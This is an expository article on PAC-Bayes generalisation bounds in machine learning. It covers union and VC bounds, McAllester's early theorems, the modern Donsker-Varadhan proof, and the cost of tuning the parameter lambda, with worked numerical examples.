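# PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds and Their Relation to Information-Theoretic Bounds

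## What does a generalisation bound promise?

A generalisation bound is a theorem in machine learning that limits how much worse a learned predictor can do on new data than on its training data. A learning algorithm chooses its predictor using the training data, so the predictor's score on that data tends to overstate how well it will do on new data. PAC-Bayes bounds are a family of generalisation bounds for algorithms that choose a probability distribution over predictors instead of a single predictor. Work on them began with John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson in 1997 and David McAllester in 1998. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the name of a learning framework that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A second family of bounds comes from information theory and depends on how much the learned predictor reveals about its training data. *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström,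 Durisi and colleagues, 2023) traces the current form of this second family to papers from 2016 and 2017, and notes that the two literatures developed on "almost parallel tracks" although they share most of their techniques. Both families extend a short calculation about finitely many predictors.

### Risk, empirical risk and the gap

A predictor w takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label. A loss function measures how bad each prediction is. Classification usually uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The formulas below assume a loss between 0 and 1.

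The risk R(w) is the expected loss of w on a fresh example. Under the 0-1 loss, it is the error rate on new data. We cannot compute the risk because we don't know the distribution the data come from, but we can easily compute the empirical risk R̂(w), which is the average loss on the n training examples in the sample S. The difference R(w) − R̂(w) is the generalisation gap.

Standard bounds assume that the data are i.i.d., meaning that the examples are independent of one another and come from the same distribution as the future data. Without independence, a larger sample may not help. If S consists of one coin flip written down n times, its average is 0 or 1 however large n is, although the true mean is one half. The bounds in this section also don't apply if the future data come from a different distribution. For example, a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* may do badly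 on Twitter (Seldin, 2025, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*).

### From one predictor to many

Suppose someone fixes w before seeing S. Its n losses are then independent draws with mean R(w), and the problem is the same as estimating the bias of a coin from n flips. Hoeffding's inequality controls the estimate. In its exponential form it states that, for any λ > 0,

E[exp(λ(R(w) − R̂(w)))] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

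Markov's inequality (a non-negative random quantity exceeds a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c) turns this into a statement about probabilities: the gap reaches ε with probability at most exp(λ²/(8n) − λε). The choice λ = 4nε makes that smallest, at exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(w) ≤ R̂(w) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

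The confidence parameter δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.039. Reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.0005, raises the term only to 0.062.

The probability is over the draw of the sample. Seldin stresses that R(w) is a fixed number and only R̂(w) is random. The inequality therefore either holds or fails for a given sample, and "95%" describes how often samples are representative enough for it to hold.

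Hoeffding's inequality holds for each w separately, but it no longer applies once the data are used to choose w. Seldin gives an example in which the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even day. There are 2n students, the sample contains n of them, and the class of predictors contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the students. Some assignment fits the sample perfectly, so its empirical risk is zero. But it can only guess for the students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total, so its risk is at least 1/4 on average.

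The standard repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With M predictors, allow each one a failure probability of δ/M. The total is then at most δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(w) ≤ R̂(w) + √( ln(M/δ) / (2n) ) for all M predictors at once.

Because the inequality holds for every predictor simultaneously, it holds for the one the algorithm returns, however the algorithm chooses it. To allow for this choice, the bound includes ln M, which grows slowly with M. In the birthday example, M is 2 to the power 2n, so the added term is at least √(ln 2), about 0.83, which is well above the actual gap.

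*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) works through a favourable case with 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples. The best classifier errs on 26% of the examples. With δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.062. A single predictor at δ = 0.0005 has the same added term, because the number of predictors divided by δ is 2,000 in both cases. With 95% confidence, the best classifier's error rate on new data is therefore at most about 0.322.

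Anyone who trains 100 models and keeps the one that scores best on a validation set is in this position. The same is true of a "test set" if its scores influenced the choice. A single final model scored once on untouched data has M = 1, so its margin is only the 0.039. For neural networks, the best bounds computed from training data are still significantly weaker than estimates from a simple train/test split, according to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026).

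### Vacuous bounds

Alquier's other example is a small neural network that passes greyscale images of 100 × 100 pixels through a layer of 100 units and outputs one of two labels. Every weight is either −1 or +1. The layer has 100 × 10,000 incoming weights and 100 outgoing weights, 1,000,100 in total, so M is 2 to the power 1,000,100. Suppose the network fits 10,000 training images perfectly, as networks often do.

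The logarithm of M is about 693,217, and ln(1/δ) adds about 3. Dividing the sum by 20,000 gives 34.66, whose square root is about 5.89. (The tutorial prints 13.58, an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the conclusion.) The theorem therefore guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5.89. Error rates can't exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it is no tighter than what we know without data.

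The term shrinks slowly as the number of images grows. With a million images it is 0.59, which is below 1 but still above the 0.5 error rate of guessing at random between the two labels. Reducing it to 0.05 would take roughly 139 million images. Accepting a larger δ would make almost no difference, because nearly all of the term comes from M.

That penalty looks too large. The calculation counts every possible network, including those that no training procedure would ever reach. It also counts two networks that agree on nearly every image as two separate chances to fail. In *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, Van Erven (2014) calls the union bound quite crude when many predictors have very similar losses.

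### Infinite classes

Real networks have real-valued weights, so M is infinite and the finite-class bound gives nothing. One can go some way by dividing the failure probability unequally. Before seeing the data, choose non-negative numbers P(w) that sum to 1, and allow predictor w a failure probability of P(w)δ. The same argument gives, for all w at once,

R(w) ≤ R̂(w) + √( (ln(1/P(w)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

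This works for any countable class, such as decision trees of every finite depth. The weights P are called a prior, although, as van Erven notes, they need not reflect prior beliefs. A badly chosen P makes the bound loose, but the bound still holds as long as the choice of P did not depend on the sample.

The argument fails for a continuum of predictors. Uncountably many positive numbers cannot have a finite sum, so all but countably many predictors must be allotted a failure probability of zero, and ln(1/0) is infinite. For instance, a Gaussian distribution over a network's weights gives every individual setting of the weights probability zero.

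In about 1970, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found one way around this problem. On a finite sample, even an infinite class of two-label classifiers produces only finitely many patterns of labels, so a union bound over patterns can replace the one over predictors. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane it is 3, because lines can split some set of three points in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen. Once n exceeds the VC dimension d, the number of patterns grows only polynomially in n, and the added term shrinks like √(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor. With enough data, the gap is then small for every predictor in the class at once, whatever the data distribution. This property is called uniform convergence, and for two-label classification it holds exactly when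 the VC dimension is finite.

Such a strong guarantee has to cover the worst distribution and the worst predictor. Hellström and colleagues judge this requirement too strict for deep networks, where training finds predictors that generalise well even though others in the class generalise badly. The bound can be uninformative even for linear classifiers. With 10,000 images of 10,000 pixels each, the added term in Seldin's version of the VC bound is 8.9, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Seldin compares this kind of bound to a buffet where customers pay at the entrance for everything they might eat. With a PAC-Bayes bound, they would pay at the exit for what they took.

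### Distributions over predictors

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a distribution over predictors. The prior P is any such distribution fixed before seeing the data. The posterior Q is any such distribution chosen after seeing it, and need not come from Bayes' rule. A randomised predictor draws a new w from Q for each prediction. Its risk is the average of R(w) under Q, and its empirical risk is the average of R̂(w) under Q.

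The charge is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expected log-ratio of the two distributions under Q:

KL(Q‖P) = E[ ln( Q(w)/P(w) ) ], with w drawn from Q.

The KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when Q equals P, positive otherwise, and infinite if Q gives positive probability to a set of predictors that has probability zero under P. It is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the usual sense.

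A finite class shows how KL(Q‖P) refines the ln M term. Let P be uniform over M predictors. If Q puts all its mass on one of them, KL(Q‖P) is ln M, as before. If Q is spread evenly over k of them, it is ln(M/k). So when ten out of 100 classifiers do equally well on the sample, KL(Q‖P) is 2.3 nats if Q is spread evenly over all ten and 4.6 if Q picks one, which makes the bound tighter for the Q that keeps all ten.

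For neural networks the usual choice is a pair of Gaussians. Let P have mean zero and standard deviation σ in each of d weights, and let Q have mean vector m and standard deviation s. For a single weight w with posterior mean m, the log-ratio is

ln(σ/s) + w²/(2σ²) − (w − m)²/(2s²).

Under Q the average of (w − m)² is s², and the average of w² is m² + s². Substituting these and summing over the d weights gives

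KL(Q‖P) = ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)·( s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²) ).

The ‖m‖² term grows as the posterior's centre moves away from the prior's. Moving one weight by one prior standard deviation adds half a nat to KL(Q‖P). The remaining terms grow as the posterior becomes narrower than the prior. A posterior ten times narrower contributes 1.81 nats per weight, or 1.8 million nats for a million weights, compared with 0.69 nats per weight for the binary network. KL(Q‖P) grows without limit as s goes to zero, so a PAC-Bayes bound with a continuous prior cannot be applied directly to one deterministic network. McAllester's theorems and their successors use KL(Q‖P) roughly in place of ln M, so the practical question is whether a network can perform well with a Q that is wide and close to P.

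Information-theoretic bounds use a related quantity, the mutual information I(W;S) between the random sample S and the predictor W that the algorithm learns from it. This is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of W and S and the product of their separate distributions, which is the joint distribution they would have if W ignored the data. It is zero when the algorithm ignores the data and at most ln M when there are M predictors. Hellström and colleagues point out that it is infinite when one continuous quantity is a deterministic function of another, as when a deterministic algorithm computes real-valued weights from real-valued data.

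### What someone with one dataset learns

Once both the data and the predictor are random, "the gap is small" can mean several things. Hellström and colleagues separate three.

A bound in expectation limits the gap averaged over all samples and over the algorithm's own randomness. Most mutual information bounds have this form. It is the easiest to prove and is useful for studying an algorithm in general, but it gives little information about the gap for any one dataset. For example, the average gap is zero if the gap is +0.3 on half of all samples and −0.3 on the other half. Risks cannot cancel in this way because they are never negative, but a bound on the average risk still gives only a weak guarantee for a single dataset. If the average risk is at most 0.05, Markov's inequality gives 95% confidence only that the risk is below 1.

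A PAC-Bayes bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, so it applies to the dataset in hand with that confidence. It limits the average risk under the posterior Q. It also holds for all posteriors simultaneously, so the user can look at the data, search for the Q with the smallest bound, and still rely on the result. However, the guarantee is for the randomised predictor. If the average risk under Q is at most 0.1, Q could still place up to a fifth of its probability on predictors that are wrong half the time.

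A single-draw bound comes closest to what a user who will deploy one network needs. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the joint draw of the sample and one predictor from Q. In the version that Alquier proves, the log-ratio ln(Q(w)/P(w)) at the drawn predictor replaces its average, the KL divergence. However, the bound no longer covers all posteriors at once. Its probability depends on how the algorithm turns samples into posteriors, so it applies only to an algorithm fixed in advance, and the user cannot search for a better Q afterwards.

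### Computable bounds and oracle bounds

Every bound so far with R̂ on the right-hand side is empirical, provided the user can also evaluate its complexity term. An empirical bound yields a certificate, such as "error at most 0.322 with 95% confidence". Alquier points out that a certificate doesn't show whether more data would improve the number or whether it is already the best that this set of predictors can do.

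Oracle bounds address that. They compare the learned predictor with the best one in the class, which only an oracle could identify. For a finite class the derivation takes one line. Apply the union bound to both directions of Hoeffding's inequality, so that with probability at least 1 − δ every R(w) is within ε = √( ln(2M/δ)/(2n) ) of R̂(w). Let ŵ have the lowest empirical risk and w* the lowest risk. Then

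R(ŵ) ≤ R̂(ŵ) + ε ≤ R̂(w*) + ε ≤ R(w*) + 2ε.

For the 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, 2ε is 0.129, so the chosen classifier is at most about 13 percentage points worse than the best of the hundred. Using four times as much data would halve this margin. The margin gives no certificate, because R(w*) is unknown and even the best of the hundred could be useless.

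## What did McAllester's first theorems prove?

A Bayesian learning algorithm starts from a prior that favours the predictors someone expects to do well, and the usual Bayesian analysis assumes that this expectation is right. VC bounds need no such assumption, but they treat every predictor in a class alike, however plausible it looked beforehand. In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, McAllester (1998) aimed to combine the advantages of both. The abstract of the journal version (1999) describes the goal as an informative prior together with guarantees "over all IID settings".

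*PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Seeger, 2002) describes this as working with two sets of assumptions. The Bayesian assumptions are used to build the classifier, while the bound assumes only that the sample is drawn i.i.d. from a completely unknown distribution.

### Earlier work

Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997), in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*, had already given a PAC guarantee for a Bayesian method. David MacKay had suggested that models with more "evidence" generalise better. The evidence is the probability that a model, averaged over its prior, gives to the observed labels. Shawe-Taylor, in *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, calls the 1997 result the first formal link between evidence and generalisation. It bounds the risk using the volume of a ball that fits inside the version space, the set of parameter settings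 that classify every training example correctly. A large ball means that many neighbouring settings fit the data. But a ball covers little of a long, thin version space, and the bound also depends on the number of dimensions.

The other forerunner was work on minimum description length, which favours predictors that are both short to write down and accurate on the data. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) describes a 1991 theorem by Andrew Barron about the predictor that minimises R̂(w) + √(ln(1/P(w))/(2n)). Its risk, averaged over samples, is at most the smallest value of R(w) + √(ln(1/P(w))/(2n)) over the class, plus √(2π/n). This is an oracle bound in expectation, so it justifies the trade-off between fit and length but does not guarantee the risk of the predictor chosen from a particular dataset.

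### The charge for description length

The 1998 theorem for countable classes gives a certificate. It is the union bound with unequal failure probabilities. Given weights P(w) that sum to at most 1, predictor w has a failure probability of P(w)δ and a margin of √( (ln(1/P(w)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Any binary code for the predictors gives such a P, provided no codeword is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^−k over all codewords, where k is the codeword's length in bits, is then at most 1. We can therefore set P(w) = 2^−k for a predictor w with a k-bit codeword, and the term ln(1/P(w)) becomes k ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit.

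With a million training examples and δ = 0.05, a predictor with a 400,000-bit description (50 kilobytes) pays

√( (400,000 × 0.693 + 3) / 2,000,000 ) ≈ 0.37.

If the predictor errs on 5% of the training examples, its error rate on new data is at most about 42%. For a predictor of 40,000,000 bits (5 megabytes), the added term is about 3.7, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The added term falls below 1 only when the description is shorter than about 2.9 bits per training example. Reducing it to 0.1 requires a description of under 29,000 bits, or about 900 weights at 32 bits each. Later work on large models therefore compresses them heavily before applying this kind of bound.

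Any code is allowed if it is fixed before anyone sees the sample, so people can use prior knowledge by giving short codewords to the predictors they expect to fit well. Langford (2005) calls the result the Occam's razor bound and proves that it cannot be improved without extra information.

### From single predictors to sets

The countable theorem has nothing to offer when every single predictor has prior probability zero. The main step of the 1998 paper was to give a guarantee for a set of predictors instead. Let U be any set with positive prior probability P(U), and let R(U) be the average risk of a predictor drawn from the prior restricted to U. If no member of U makes an error on the training data, then

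R(U) ≤ ( ln(1/P(U)) + ln(1/δ) + 2 ln n + 1 ) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all such sets at once, so U may depend on the sample and can even be the whole version space. P(U) is then the probability that a random draw from the prior fits all the data, which is the evidence when the model assumes noise-free labels. The bound has no dimension term and uses the whole version space, not just a ball inside it. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) bases its bound for neural networks on this theorem.

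The ordinary union bound was vacuous for the network with 1,000,100 binary weights and 10,000 training images. Suppose one weight setting in 2^1000 fits all the images. Then ln(1/P(U)) is 693, and the average error rate of the settings that fit is at most 7.2%. Now suppose the labels were chosen by coin flips. Any given setting fits 10,000 random labels with probability 2^−10,000, so on average that fraction of the settings fits. With P(U) at that value, the bound is about 70%, which is above the true error rate of 50%, as it should be. The ordinary union bound uses the total number of networks, which is the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

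### The quantifier reversal lemma

A fixed predictor w with risk R(w) gets all n examples right with probability (1 − R(w))^n, which is at most exp(−nR(w)). Define d(w,S) to be exp(−nR(w)) if w makes no errors on the sample S, and 1 otherwise. A small d means that w makes no errors on S although its risk is high. Small values are rare because, for each w, the probability over samples that d(w,S) ≤ t is at most t.

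So for every predictor, most samples are good. The proof needs the quantifiers the other way round: for most samples, nearly all predictors are good, where the prior measures "nearly all". Markov's inequality is enough for one fixed level α. The prior probability of the predictors with d ≤ αδ is at most αδ on average, so it exceeds α with probability at most δ. But the proof will need an α that depends on P(U), which is unknown until the data arrive. McAllester's quantifier reversal lemma covers every α simultaneously, at a small price set by a number β between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, for every α > 0, all but a fraction α of the prior satisfies

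d(w,S) ≥ (αβδ)^(1/(1−β)).

The proof applies Markov's inequality twice. For a fixed w, d is at most t with probability at most t, so the average of d^(β−1) over samples is at most 1/β, the value it would have if d were uniform on [0,1]. This holds for each w, so it also holds after averaging over w drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the average of d^(β−1) under P is at most 1/(βδ). For any such sample, applying Markov's inequality again, this time over predictors, shows that for every α, at most a fraction α of the prior has d^(β−1) above 1/(αβδ). Rearranging gives the lemma. The second application does not increase the failure probability beyond δ, because the sample is already fixed.

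For a predictor without training errors, the lemma becomes

R(w) ≤ ln(1/(αβδ)) / ((1−β)n).

Setting β = 1/n and α = P(U)/n limits the exceptions to at most a fraction 1/n of U. Each has risk at most 1, so together they add at most 1/n to the average. The rest of U adds at most the bound above, which is ln(n²/(P(U)δ))/n. Adding the two gives the theorem for sets. The term 2 ln n comes from covering all α at once and from keeping the exceptions rare within U.

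The same steps work when U contains predictors with training errors. Starting from Hoeffding's inequality, they give

R(U) ≤ R̂(U) + √( (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(1/δ) + 2 ln n) / (2n) ) + 1/n.

### Arbitrary posteriors

Restricting the prior to U is an all-or-nothing choice: a predictor is either out or keeps its prior weight relative to the others. McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, extended the guarantee to any posterior. Write R(Q) and R̂(Q) for the average risk and average empirical risk under Q. In the form that became standard, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

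R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2) / (2n − 1) ).

If Q is the prior restricted to U, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(U)). If Q puts all its mass on one predictor w in a countable class, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(w)). The KL term therefore includes both earlier penalties as special cases.

The constants come from the proof, which bounds a single average instead of using the quantifier reversal. Let Δ(w) be the absolute gap |R(w) − R̂(w)|. For fixed w, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of Δ(w) ≥ x is at most 2exp(−2nx²). Integrating this tail bound shows that the average of exp((2n−1)Δ(w)²) over samples is at most 4n. The exponent uses 2n − 1 because the integral would be infinite with 2n. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of exp((2n−1)Δ(w)²) under P is at most 4n/δ.

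The last step is to find how large the average gap under Q can be within that limit. McAllester explains in the 2003 paper that the 1999 proof maximised the average of Δ, and that Robert Schapire then suggested maximising the average of Δ² instead. That maximum is (KL(Q‖P) + ln(4n/δ))/(2n − 1). Its square root bounds the average gap, and rounding ln 4, about 1.39, up to 2 gives the stated theorem. Modern proofs replace the constrained maximisation with a general inequality that relates averages under Q to averages under P.

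### The best posterior is a Gibbs distribution

McAllester showed in 2003 that, for a finite class, the Q with the smallest bound is a Gibbs posterior, with weights proportional to P(w)exp(−λR̂(w)). Setting the derivative of the bound with respect to each Q(w) to a common value gives this form, together with a condition on λ:

λ = 2√( (2n − 1)(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2) ).

For n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and a KL of 5 nats, λ is about 368. If two predictors have equal prior weights and one has a training error one percentage point higher, it gets about a fortieth of the other's weight. The condition is circular because the KL depends on λ. Several values of λ may satisfy it, and not all of them need be optimal.

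A cruder posterior does nearly as well. Keep the prior on those predictors whose empirical risk lies in a band of width 1/n, and discard the rest. For the best position of the band, and under mild conditions, the resulting bound exceeds the optimum by at most 1/n outside the square root and an extra ln n inside it. For large n, the smallest achievable bound is therefore roughly the minimum over r of

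r + √( ln(1/p(r)) / (2n) ),

where p(r) is the prior density of predictors with empirical risk r. The bound is good if plenty of prior probability sits at a low training loss. This result requires a loss that varies continuously with the parameters, which rules out the 0-1 loss.

*Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) shows that the error of a single predictor drawn from the Gibbs posterior also falls as the prior volume of predictors with similar or smaller training error grows. The paper presents this result as theoretical support for flat minima, which are wide regions of parameter space where the loss stays low.

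### Where the first bounds were loose

The ln n + 2 in the 1999 theorem makes the bound loose on small problems. In the earlier example with 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, if ten classifiers do equally well, spreading Q over all ten reduces the KL from 4.6 to 2.3 nats, but ln n + 2 adds 8.9. The term added to the training error is then 0.084, while the plain union bound gives 0.062 for any one of the ten. Even with a KL of zero, the term would be 0.077. With a uniform prior and 1,000 examples, the theorem gives a tighter bound than the union bound only if Q covers more than about 7,400 similarly good predictors. McAllester had much larger collections in mind, such as the exponentially many ways of pruning a decision tree. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) gives a short proof with ln(2n) in place of ln n + 2, which is 1.3 nats smaller.

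The 1999 theorem has a more serious weakness when the training error is zero. In the example where one network in 2^1000 fits 10,000 images, the 1998 theorem for sets gave a bound of 7.2%. The 1999 theorem gives 18.8% for the same posterior, because it takes a square root whatever the training error is. Seeger, and later Maurer, removed most of this increase by measuring the gap between training error and true error with kl(q‖p) instead of a plain difference.

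The theorems were also narrow in scope. Alquier notes that the original bounds covered only the 0-1 loss, although the 2003 version allows any loss between 0 and 1. All of them assume i.i.d. data. The theorem for arbitrary posteriors applies to a randomised predictor, but practitioners who keep many predictors usually let them vote. When a majority vote is wrong, predictors with at least half of Q's weight are wrong, so the vote's error rate is at most 2R(Q). McAllester expected averaging to do better than random selection, but left proving a better guarantee as an open problem.

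Langford, Seeger and Megiddo, in *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*, used the 1999 theorem to bound the error of a vote directly. They approximated the vote by N random draws from Q, which multiplies the KL by N. The bound is useful if the vote is correct by a clear margin on most training examples. It improves when the weight is spread over more predictors, whereas Occam-style bounds had seemed to count against averaging because a combination of many predictors takes longer to describe than one.

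They tried this on artificial data with 10,000 simple classifiers, each independently right 75% of the time, so the ideal vote weights them all equally. Given few examples, the boosting algorithm AdaBoost put all its weight on one classifier that happened to make no errors on them, which gives a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from a uniform prior. Gibbs weights kept the KL low at every sample size tested, from 10 to 150 examples.

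## How is a PAC-Bayes bound proved today?

Current proofs use the Donsker-Varadhan variational formula in place of McAllester's constrained maximisation. With it, the rest of the proof takes only a few lines. The version below is essentially Olivier Catoni's, in the simplified form that Alquier teaches.

### Changing the distribution

Hoeffding's inequality controls the gap of one fixed predictor, so it also controls averages under a prior that ignores the data. The user wants an average under Q, which depends on the data. Replacing an average under Q with one under P is a change of measure, and its price is the KL divergence. Let h be any bounded function that assigns a number to each predictor, and write E_P and E_Q for averages over w drawn from P and Q. The formula states that

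ln E_P[exp(h(w))] = max over Q of { E_Q[h(w)] − KL(Q‖P) }.

To prove it, let G be the distribution with weights G(w) = P(w)exp(h(w)) / E_P[exp(h)]. For any Q, the log-ratio ln(Q/G) equals ln(Q/P) − h + ln E_P[exp(h)]. Averaging under Q gives

KL(Q‖G) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[h] + ln E_P[exp(h)].

The left side is never negative, so E_Q[h] − KL(Q‖P) is at most ln E_P[exp(h)] for every Q. The left side is zero when Q = G, so G attains the maximum.

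The KL limits how much weight a posterior can put on misleading predictors. For example, suppose that, on some sample, predictors with a misleadingly low training error make up a millionth of the prior. Let h be ln(1,000,000), about 13.8, on those predictors and 0 on the rest. Then E_P[exp(h)] is just under 2, and the formula implies that Q's total weight on them is at most (KL(Q‖P) + 0.69)/13.8. That is 12% for a KL of 1 nat and 41% for 5 nats. At 13.8 nats there is no limit, because Q could be the prior restricted to the misleading predictors.

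### The proof, line by line

Fix λ > 0 before seeing the data, and write E_S for an average over samples. For a single predictor w, Hoeffding's inequality in its exponential form is

E_S[ exp( λ(R(w) − R̂(w)) − λ²/(8n) ) ] ≤ 1.

This holds for every w, so it still holds after averaging over the prior:

E_P E_S[ exp( λ(R(w) − R̂(w)) − λ²/(8n) ) ] ≤ 1.

Now swap the two averages:

E_S E_P[ exp( λ(R(w) − R̂(w)) − λ²/(8n) ) ] ≤ 1.

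The swap is the step that needs a prior independent of the data. If P changed with the sample, we could not swap the averages over P and over samples, and Hoeffding's inequality would no longer apply. In the earlier birthday example, P could then put all its mass on the assignment that fits the sample, and Q could equal P. The training error and the KL would both be zero. With 1,000 students in the sample and δ = 0.05, the bound would put the risk below 4%, although the risk is at least 25% on average. Hellström and colleagues note that independence is convenient but not strictly required, because a data-dependent prior is allowed if one can bound the last average in some other way.

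In that last line, the inner average is over the prior with the sample held fixed, so the Donsker-Varadhan formula applies. Taking h(w) to be the whole exponent gives

E_S[ exp( max over Q of { λ(R(Q) − R̂(Q)) − KL(Q‖P) − λ²/(8n) } ) ] ≤ 1.

This makes the result hold for every posterior at once. The maximum is taken inside the average over samples, so the expression in braces cannot exceed it, whichever Q the user picks after seeing S.

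Markov's inequality finishes the proof. The exponential exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the maximum is at most ln(1/δ). Dividing by λ and rearranging gives the linear bound, for all Q at once:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + λ/(8n) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ.

The proof never counts predictors, so the class can be infinite. Van Erven describes the method as a continuous version of the union bound.

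### The Gibbs posterior and λ

For a fixed λ, the bound depends on Q only through R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ. Applying the Donsker-Varadhan formula again, with h(w) = −λR̂(w), shows that the Gibbs posterior, proportional to P(w)exp(−λR̂(w)), minimises this sum. Unlike in McAllester's version, the class can be infinite, and λ is a free parameter instead of the solution of an equation.

λ sets the exchange rate between training error and divergence from the prior. With λ = 247, lowering the average training error by one percentage point is worth 2.47 nats of KL. When λ is close to zero, the Gibbs posterior is almost the same as the prior. As λ grows, the Gibbs posterior concentrates on the predictors with the lowest training error, but the term λ/(8n) grows too.

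With a uniform prior on M predictors and a Q that picks one of them, the added terms are λ/(8n) + ln(M/δ)/λ. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

λ = √( 8n ln(M/δ) ),

and it is then √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)), exactly as in the union bound. For 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, λ is 247 and the margin is the familiar 0.062. (Alquier's tutorial prints √(8n/ln(M/δ)) for this case, which is a misprint. It would give λ = 32 and a margin of 0.238.)

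If ten of the 100 classifiers do equally well and Q is spread evenly over them, the margin at λ = 247 falls to 0.052. The best λ for this Q is 206, but using it would reduce the margin by less than 0.001. In general, a λ that is twice or half the best value makes the margin 25% larger than it would be at the best λ.

The choice of λ affects a Gibbs posterior's predictions as well as its bound. If the final predictor is instead the one with the lowest training error, λ appears only in the calculation of the bound. Alquier warns that when the bound is loose, the λ that minimises it is unlikely to perform well in practice.

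### What it costs to tune λ

The best λ for a given posterior is √(8n(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))), which depends on the data through the KL. Inserting it would give a margin of √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), but the theorem holds only for a λ chosen independently of the data. With δ = 0.05, the bound for each λ may fail on 5% of samples, and these samples can differ between values of λ. The smallest bound over many values of λ could therefore fail on more than 5% of samples.

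This mistake is easy to make. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2021) points out an incorrect statement in each of two 2020 papers by Hellström and Durisi. Both papers optimised the parameter without accounting for that choice in the bound. Hellström and colleagues warn against this in their later monograph.

Countable classes are an exception when Q picks a single predictor w, because the KL is then ln(1/P(w)), which is known for each w in advance. Van Erven shows that each predictor can therefore have its own λ, chosen before the data arrive, without loosening the bound.

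In other cases the usual remedy is to fix a grid of k values of λ beforehand, allow each a failure probability of δ/k, and use whichever value gives the smallest bound. This adds ln k to the numerator KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ). An arithmetic grid 1, 2, …, n adds ln n, while a geometric grid of powers of e up to n adds only about ln ln n. If the best λ lies within the geometric grid's range, some grid value is within a factor of √e of it, and using that value instead raises the margin by at most 13%.

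Van Erven shortens the grid further by noting that the best λ cannot be much below √n. In the running example, the best λ is at least 155, and it exceeds 1,000 only if the margin is above 0.25 anyway. Two values are enough for the range from 155 to 1,000. The table gives the resulting margins for 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a Q that picks one classifier.

| Values of λ allowed | Number of values | Nats added | Margin |
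|---|---|---|---|
| 247 only | 1 | 0 | 0.062 |
| 255 and 694 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.064 |
| 1, e, e², …, e⁶ | 7 | 1.9 | 0.074 |
| 1, 2, 3, …, 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.085 |

With a million examples, the arithmetic grid would add 13.8 nats and the powers of e would add 2.6. *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning* (Catoni, 2006) uses a geometric grid with no upper end. It assigns the k-th power, counting from zero, a failure probability of δ/((k+1)(k+2)), so the probabilities still sum to δ.

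### Three guarantees from one inequality

The same exponential inequality also yields bounds in expectation and single-draw bounds. Hellström and colleagues trace this approach to Catoni and to Zhang's *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy* (2006).

Fix an algorithm that turns each sample into a posterior Q. Go back to the line that follows the swap, and rewrite the average under P as an average under Q by multiplying by P(w)/Q(w). The result is

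E_S E_Q[ exp(B(w,S)) ] ≤ 1, where B(w,S) = λ(R(w) − R̂(w)) − ln(Q(w)/P(w)) − λ²/(8n).

We can get B out of the exponential in two ways. Markov's inequality shows that B is at most ln(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponential, so we can also move the average inside the exponential and bound the average of B with no failure probability.

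Applying Markov's inequality to the sample and the drawn predictor together gives the single-draw bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over both,

R(w) ≤ R̂(w) + λ/(8n) + ( ln(Q(w)/P(w)) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ.

Applying Jensen's inequality to the draw of w, and then Markov's to the sample, replaces the log-ratio with its average, KL(Q‖P). That is the PAC-Bayes bound. Applying Jensen's inequality to both gives the bound in expectation, which has no δ:

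E_S[R(Q)] ≤ E_S[R̂(Q)] + λ/(8n) + E_S[KL(Q‖P)] / λ.

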